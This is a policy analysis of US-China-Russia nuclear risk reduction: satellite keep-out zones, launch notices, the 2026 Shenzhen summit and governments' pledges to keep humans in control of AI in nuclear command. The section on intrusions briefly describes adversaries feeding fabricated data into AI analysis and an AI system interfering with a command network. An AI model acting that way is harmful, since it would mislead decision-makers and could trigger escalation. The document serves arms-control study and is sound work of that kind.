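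Acton and colleagues proposed that each country keep its state-owned satellites at least 700 kilometres from those that the other two had declared. In an orbit about 36,000 kilometres above the Earth, that is slightly less than one degree of the circle, which is about 740 kilometres.

There is room for such zones. About a hundred Chinese, Russian and American satellites were in this orbit at the time, and if evenly spaced, they would have been some 2,660 kilometres apart. Some sat closer together, but the governments would have had to move only seven satellites to create the zones. A distance of two degrees would have given more warning but required moving fifteen.

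The distance gives the owner time to react. A satellite that is saving fuel takes about a day to travel from the edge of a zone to the centre, at an average of 29 kilometres an hour relative to its target. It could make the trip in six hours, at about 117 kilometres an hour, by burning as much fuel as a communications satellite normally uses in a year to hold its position. Making the trip in less than an hour would take a prohibitive amount of fuel.

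If the owner checks the area every three hours, an attacking satellite might cross the boundary just after a check and travel about 350 kilometres before the next. The owner would then have three hours to move the target or contact the other government. Checking every two hours would leave four hours. Without the zones, a rival could station a satellite 50 kilometres away in advance, and at the same average speed it would arrive in less than half an hour. These figures are simplified, since satellites follow curved paths.

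The proposal allows an exception for satellites moving to a new position. The owner would give 24 hours' notice, keep its satellite at least 250 kilometres from the other country's, and bring only one satellite at a time into that country's zones. From 250 kilometres, a fast approach would take a little over two hours. This exception is the weakest part of the plan, although the other country would know when to watch and would have only one satellite to follow.

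The zones would also cover Molniya orbits, the long elliptical paths that Russia uses for its early-warning satellites. Two satellites on different Molniya orbits can pass close together by chance, so each country would warn the other a day ahead but neither would have to change course.

Checking compliance would be harder than with launch notices. Ordinary telescopes do not work in daylight or through cloud, and sensors in space cannot point too close to the sun. Canada's NEOSSat satellite cannot observe any given geostationary satellite for about six hours a day, which is as long as a fast approach would take. An attacker could use such a gap if the defender had no other sensor.

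Acton and colleagues thought the United States could probably already verify the agreement, at least for most of the orbit, but were unsure whether Russia and China could. They expected both to acquire the ability anyway, because every country wants to know what is near its most valuable satellites. The lists of protected satellites would be confidential, which might ease China's dislike of transparency.

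The military objection is harder to answer. China and Russia appear to want the ability to threaten American satellites, on which US forces depend heavily. The paper argues that both countries are putting more of their own military satellites into high orbits and so have more to lose. It also acknowledges that a zone cannot physically stop an attack.

### Zhao's objection

Tong Zhao's *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (2024) suggests that better technical design may not be enough to persuade Beijing. It finds that Chinese officials increasingly want to stabilise political relations with the United States before discussing nuclear issues. For Chinese leaders, stability means first of all that Washington accepts the legitimacy of their political system and respects what they call China's core interests. American officials have usually wanted to keep nuclear risk separate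 from such disputes, but Beijing now considers the political threat more serious than the nuclear risk.

Zhao also finds that many Chinese experts consider accidental escalation less likely than Americans do. They think that the danger of nuclear war comes from American aggression and that Washington is therefore responsible for removing it. There is also a growing belief in China that stressing the risk of nuclear war could restrain the United States in a crisis. People who believe this have a reason to refuse measures that make crises safer.

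This is a bigger problem for keep-out zones than for launch notices. Chinese experts defend anti-satellite weapons as a necessary answer to American dominance in space, so accepting the zones would mean weakening a threat Beijing values. Giving launch notices would be a much smaller concession. Both proposals also have the drawback of being political rather than legally binding commitments, because Zhao reports that Chinese diplomats have become more likely to reject codes of conduct and insist on legally binding agreements.

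His 2025 essay gives more reason for pessimism. If the rivalry rests on irreconcilable values, the political settlement that Beijing wants first may never come, and a government that waits for it will go without protection against mistakes.

Technical measures would still help if Zhao is right, because they are meant for rivals who distrust each other. Moscow and Washington set up their hotline within a year of the Cuban missile crisis. Zhao himself describes how Beijing feared a surprise attack before the 2020 American election, and how General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, called his Chinese counterpart to reassure him. The calls addressed that dangerous belief while political relations were very bad. A permanent channel would make such contact less dependent on one general's initiative.

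His findings are therefore stronger evidence that China will refuse these measures than that the measures would fail. However, a government that expects a surprise attack may not believe a notice from the country it fears, even if the details match. Rather than wait, Zhao wants the two governments to discuss principles of behaviour at a high level, hold a security dialogue and sponsor joint studies by their experts. Leaders who had agreed on such principles could more easily tell their officials to negotiate a notification agreement.

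### From suspended talks to the Shenzhen summit

In November 2023 American officials met their Chinese counterparts in Washington for arms control talks and suggested practical steps to reduce risk. They later said China had given no substantive answer. On 17 July 2024, the day Carnegie published Zhao's report, China's foreign ministry announced that it had suspended the talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan, which was the link between political and nuclear issues that Zhao had described.

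Two months later China fired a long-range missile into the Pacific, its first such test there since the 1980s. The Pentagon said it had received some advance notice. Beijing was thus willing to warn Washington on this occasion, although the two countries still had no agreement requiring it.

New START expired in February 2026 without a successor. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, attributes this mainly to Russia's war in Ukraine and to American concern that the US arsenal might be too small as China's grew. The political measures of 2021 were supposed to accompany a treaty on long-range weapons, and now there is none. New START had also made the 1988 US-Russian notification agreement legally binding. Perry World House doubts that governments can rebuild the treaty-based system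 among three major nuclear powers, which makes narrower agreements more important.

One possible trade has become harder to make. Acton and colleagues had suggested that Washington promise not to test or deploy missile defences in space if China stopped producing fissile material for weapons. President Trump's Golden Dome plan, announced in January 2025, includes interceptors in space, so he would have to cut back his own programme to make that offer.

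The US, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026, during an Asia-Pacific summit. *Trump, Xi, Putin begin historic meeting with Ukraine war on agenda* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) called the three-way meeting unprecedented. Trump opened by saying the three were well placed to discuss reducing the number of nuclear weapons, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (The Straits Times, 2026).

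The declaration they issued, published in full by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), repeats the main sentence of the five powers' 2022 statement on nuclear war. In it, the three countries also promise that they "will conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing proliferation. It sets no date or agenda, and does not mention arms reductions, launch notices, communication channels or satellites.

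The day before the summit, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) said that a commitment from the leaders, with clear directives to start expert dialogues, would be a significant outcome. The declaration contains the commitment but no directives. It still went further than some observers had expected. *STRATDELA Issue 47* (2026), a newsletter on strategic issues, had argued that the three-way format held no interest for Moscow or Beijing. After the Shenzhen summit, China still thinks such talks are premature while the American and Russian arsenals are so much larger than its own, and Russia would still rather bring in other nuclear powers.

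The three governments have not publicly adopted any of the nine proposals. If the promised dialogue begins, launch notification is the most realistic place to start. It limits no weapons and needs no inspections, China already has a similar agreement with Russia, and the P5 process could later extend it to Britain and France. The main remaining task is to set up a channel between Beijing and Washington.

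## How emerging technology and AI entered the agenda

The satellite keep-out zones of 2021 grew out of an older worry at the program. In *Escalation Through Entanglement*, Acton (2018) argued that a conventional attack on a satellite or radar that also serves nuclear forces could start a nuclear war. AI reached the agenda a few years later, and governments wrote the commitments on it.

### How a conventional attack could turn nuclear

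Acton's main example is American early warning. The satellites and radars used to detect nuclear missiles also detect conventional ones, and can help missile defences intercept them. China or Russia would therefore have a strong incentive to destroy some of these sensors in a conventional war. Even a few successful strikes could leave Washington much less able to tell whether nuclear missiles were on the way.

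Acton calls one route from there to nuclear use "misinterpreted warning". Suppose that China, in a war over Taiwan, disables an American early-warning satellite so that Chinese conventional missiles can get through to air bases in the Pacific. Washington would know that China had attacked a system that detects nuclear strikes, but not why, and might conclude that such a strike was coming. It might then threaten or prepare to use nuclear weapons, even though China had not planned a nuclear strike.

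Crisis instability is the risk that a government will use its nuclear weapons because it fears losing them or the means to command them. American strikes on Chinese or Russian command systems could create that fear even if the United States only wanted to disrupt conventional operations.

The "damage-limitation window" concerns American plans to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons to limit the damage they can do. Those plans depend on sensors and communications. If officials thought they were about to lose these systems, they might fear that it would be too late to limit the damage once the war turned nuclear, and act early. Acton later added a preface because readers could take this to mean that the United States was able to disarm China or Russia. He thinks it cannot do so now or in the foreseeable future. But leaders in a large war might still be reluctant to give up the option, partly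 because they might not know how ineffective it would be.

All of this requires a government to assume the worst about a damaged satellite, though it could instead wait, call its opponent or respond in kind. Acton argues that the pressure to act would still be serious, because the attacker would have good military reasons to strike and the victim would have poor information afterwards.

In 2018 he thought countries could take only unilateral steps at first. The main one was to reorganise government so that the people who plan wars, buy equipment and advise leaders in a crisis took these risks into account. Agreed limits on threatening behaviour might follow in the longer term. The keep-out zones proposed three years later would be one such limit.

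### Intrusions into command systems

Acton saw a further danger in computer networks. An intruder may break into an early-warning system only to copy data, but the owner may think the intruder is trying to shut the system down. Examining the intrusion may not reveal its purpose, because the access needed to read a system is often enough to damage it. Launch notices and keep-out zones do not address this danger because neither covers software.

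Pranay Vaddi, who helped write the program's 2020 and 2021 arms control proposals, later became senior director for arms control on the US National Security Council. In *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 ChinaTalk interview, he says some outside experts worry that AI agents in nuclear command would give hackers new ways in. An adversary might, for instance, plant fabricated information in the analysis that reaches a president. Vaddi suspects that scholars have focused on such cyber risks a little too much, given how slowly AI is entering this work.

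In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), by contrast, Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to put AI into both conventional forces and nuclear command. Outsiders cannot easily determine the pace because the governments keep most of the details secret.

An intrusion could also occur without anyone ordering it. The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026) describes a scenario in which an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network, leaving Washington or Beijing only minutes to work out the other government's role. That government would face the espionage problem Acton describes, with one more explanation to rule out.

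### How governments came to promise human control

None of the program's nine proposals from 2021 concerned AI. The official commitments can be traced to the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In 2021 the commission recommended that the major powers affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons", according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. It also wanted Washington to hold separate talks with Russia and China about AI's effect on crises.

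Chris McGuire, who worked for the commission and then at the White House, told ChinaTalk that in mid-2021 he suggested the United States declare that it would not use AI for nuclear decisions. Defence Department officials found the idea odd. The declaration went into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the administration's main statement of nuclear policy, "almost because they had bigger fish to fry". It appeared in a paragraph on unintended escalation.

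Other governments made promises of their own, but chose different words.

| Date | Who made the commitment | What people must control |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Britain | "our nuclear weapons", whatever AI its strategic systems use |
| August 2022 | United States, Britain and France | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| October 2022 | United States (Nuclear Posture Review) | The same actions, for the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
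| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| Fiscal year 2025 | US Congress | "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions |
| November 2025 | China | "all relevant weapons systems" |
| February 2026 | India | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" |
| 2026 | Russia | A "decisive role" for human judgement in the nuclear field |

Vaddi calls the American sentence a first among the five nuclear-weapon states and says that Britain and France adopted versions later in 2022. But Britain published its promise in a defence AI strategy in June, and the three allies submitted theirs to the NPT review conference in August, before the American review came out in October. Officials may have drafted the American text much earlier.

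Washington then spent about two years seeking something similar from China. Biden and Xi affirmed their sentence at a meeting in November 2024, four months after Beijing suspended arms control talks over Taiwan. Vaddi does not call it an agreement, but he counts it as a win that both governments' accounts of the meeting included the same sentence. McGuire adds that China is rarely willing to say anything on nuclear policy. The sentence is a partial exception to Zhao's finding that Beijing wants political relations settled first. But China gave up little, since the sentence limited no weapons and required no inspections.

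Vaddi's career connects the program to this diplomacy but doesn't show that the program's ideas shaped it. By his own account McGuire was more involved in the 2022 sentence, and he credits think tanks and academics in general with discussing AI for some years beforehand. The program's clearer contribution is its earlier work on entanglement, which explains why mistakes in warning systems matter so much.

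### What "informing and executing" adds

The 2022 commitments cover more than the Biden–Xi sentence. Suppose that software analyzes satellite data and reports ten missiles heading for the United States. An aide passes the report on, the president orders retaliation, and other software routes the order. This satisfies the Biden–Xi sentence because a person made the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2022 commitments also require human control over the report that informed the decision and the steps that carried it out, at least where they were "critical".

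It is unclear how much human control is meant. In 2012 the US Defense Department defined a weapon with a human "in the loop" as one that needs a human operator to select and authorise specific targets. With a human only "on the loop", the system can act without permission, but the operator can intervene to stop it. Those definitions suit a weapon choosing a target but are hard to apply to a warning centre, where an officer with two minutes to confirm what a screen shows is arguably in the loop but can check almost nothing.

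Congress asked for human actions in the execution of a president's decisions. It may have meant that a regional commander given authority to use nuclear weapons must also be in the loop. Vaddi reads the request this way and thinks it goes further than the Nuclear Posture Review, the three-country text or the statement with China.

The Trump administration kept the 2022 commitment in its national report to the 2026 review conference, promising a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions", but dropped the phrase "all actions critical to". The change could make the promise broader, because it is no longer limited to "critical" actions, or looser, because it no longer covers every action. The Arms Control Association treats the new text as a reaffirmation. In early 2026, during a dispute with the AI company Anthropic, a Pentagon spokesman used a narrower version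 that covered only the decision to employ nuclear weapons.

### Russia, the review conference and the General Assembly

Russia has mostly acted alone. In a December 2024 comment to the UN, it called human control an important constraint on weapons that use AI. But it opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not define them. In its 2026 report to the review conference, Russia promises strict oversight of nuclear weapons by its highest military and political leadership.

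Russia still has Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union built to allow retaliation even if an attack had killed the leadership. McGuire says no other country has automated its decisions in this way, and attributes the automation to Moscow's doubts about whether its people would carry out the order. Whether human judgement plays the promised "decisive role" in Perimeter depends on how much the system can do without people.

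France likewise recalled its August 2022 promise in its report to the 2026 conference. The conference adopted no final document, so these remained national positions. The five powers have not made the promise jointly. Their January 2022 joint statement did not mention AI, and they had issued no later one by the spring of 2026.

The UN General Assembly went further than any of the five when it passed the resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* on 1 December 2025, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. Its first paragraph, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reproduces, demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons.

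The United States and Russia had opposed the text in committee, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The United Nations also lists France, Israel and North Korea among the opponents. France and the United States voted against a demand for human control three years after promising it themselves. A likely reason is the text's scope, since a government that intends to keep a person in charge of nuclear decisions may still object to other countries setting rules for its whole command system.

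RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, points out that every nuclear-weapon state opposed the resolution or abstained, but thinks the resolution gives governments a platform for further discussion. Non-nuclear states have kept using such platforms. On 4 December 2026, the members of the treaty banning nuclear weapons asked all nuclear-armed states to keep the weapons under human control, citing the risks of AI. Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* reported that the nuclear powers did not attend the meeting.

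### What the program's scholars have added

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) includes a background paper that Panda wrote for a roundtable in Washington on 10 February 2026. In it, he asks what people who worry about advanced AI can learn from the nuclear age, and several of his answers are discouraging.

NPT inspections are possible because only a few materials can fuel a bomb, and physicists can estimate how much of them is dangerous. People often propose computing power as the AI equivalent of these materials. Panda thinks the comparison has serious limits, since data, training methods and system design also matter, and private firms make and sell the hardware. He admires the NPT's bargain between states with and without the bomb but expects a similar bargain for AI to be very hard to construct.

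Panda recommends that the United States expand its Personnel Reliability Program, which vets everyone who works with nuclear weapons, as AI spreads into command systems. He cites reports of people whose behaviour changed after they interacted with AI. He also notes that misperception, poor communication and badly run organisations drove the most dangerous moments of the nuclear age, including the Cuban missile crisis. His paper does not discuss the statements on human control, but his point is relevant to them because a human in the loop is a safeguard only if that person is reliable and has the training and time to question the AI's output.

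Zhao joined Kimball and OpenAI's Jason Pruet on a panel on AI in nuclear weapon systems on 14 July 2026, during an assembly of Nobel laureates and other experts in and near Rome. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) reports that the participants called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command. Negotiators would first have to agree on what counts as reckless. More than 200 people attended, so their joint declaration is a poor guide to Zhao's own view. His earlier research suggests that a treaty might appeal to Chinese diplomats, who increasingly prefer legally binding agreements to codes of conduct.

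### Is a shared statement a useful first step?

Supporters can argue that a shared statement rules out the worst use of AI before anyone depends on it. McGuire thinks keeping the first nuclear decision with a president has few drawbacks, while handing it to a machine would add substantial risk for minimal benefit. He wants to keep that limit clear because few other clear limits are available. He also rejects the slogan "no AI in nuclear command". He thinks AI will greatly improve early warning, and Vaddi adds that faster detection might give a president more time to think. A narrow promise has the advantage of allowing those uses.

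Diplomats can also build on a statement. Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, and the Chinese account affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control", echoing the 2024 sentence. The American account announced a regular dialogue on what it calls super intelligence and a channel for reporting incidents. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) regards these as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. Perry World House is also hopeful and suggests that governments may find it easier to agree on AI in the nuclear field than on other nuclear questions or other uses of AI.

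The critics answer that governments have renounced something none of them wanted to do. Perry World House itself says governments found the image of an algorithm launching missiles relatively easy to disavow. A person making the decision on bad information is the likelier danger. Boris Yeltsin was part of the decision process during the Norwegian rocket scare of 1995, and the human-control statements would not have changed the warning he received.

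Kimball therefore calls the principle necessary but insufficient. AI could shorten the time for judgement and give commanders a preset list of responses that leaves out more creative ones. Leaders under stress may also trust a machine over their own judgement, even though AI systems can sound confident when they are wrong. At the Federation of American Scientists roundtable, one panelist argued that slowness is useful because diplomats need time to defuse a crisis.

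The largest gap in the statement with China is conventional war. Vaddi imagines a president approving a plan to destroy China's nuclear forces, after which autonomous conventional weapons already in the region find and strike mobile missile launchers. He sees a possible benefit, since the United States might then need fewer nuclear weapons. The statement would not apply, because the president would have made the decision and the American weapons would not be nuclear. But China would be losing its nuclear deterrent, and Acton fears that a government in that position would launch its nuclear weapons while it still could.

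AI may also help to find missile submarines, which countries count on to survive a first strike. Promises about who decides to use nuclear weapons do not address this risk. McGuire is deeply worried about it and is not confident that submarines will stay hidden for even five to ten more years. Vaddi thinks such detection is not close, but that even a 10 percent rise in the risk to submarines could change how the United States deploys its forces.

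The critics explain better where the danger lies, and Vaddi does not really dispute their account, since he too treats the statement as a start. The remaining dispute is over whether governments will go on to the harder subjects. Their record up to the summer of 2026 was poor. In July the Arms Control Association found that the major nuclear-armed states had no agreed definitions and were not actively discussing how to put the principle into practice. The September dialogue is the first sign of a second step between Washington and Beijing, though it concerns advanced AI in general and may never cover nuclear warning systems.

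### What could be verified

A promise to keep humans in control is much harder to check than a launch notice. Radar can confirm a launch, but no sensor shows whether an officer or a program analyzed the radar data, and a government could change its software after an inspector left. Vaddi says the hard part of putting the statements into practice is learning how each military uses AI, which is "a well-kept secret".

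Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to report regularly on the AI tools in their nuclear operations and to accept independent audits. He also proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would stop an AI-enabled action that could lead to nuclear escalation. Auditors with security clearance could probably check these systems in their own country, but a rival state would have to trust their findings because no government is likely to show an adversary the inside of its command system.

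Testing methods may be easier to share. The roundtable report recommends tests for false alarms and deliberate manipulation, with operators and software tested together. Perry World House notes that much AI comes from private companies, so some standards and tests are already public and governments could refer to them in an agreement. Beijing and Washington could adopt the same test without describing their systems to each other, although neither could confirm the other's results.

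Lonergan points out that the September arrangements include no verification or enforcement, but the incident channel is the easiest part to judge because each government will at least know whether the other reports incidents and answers calls.
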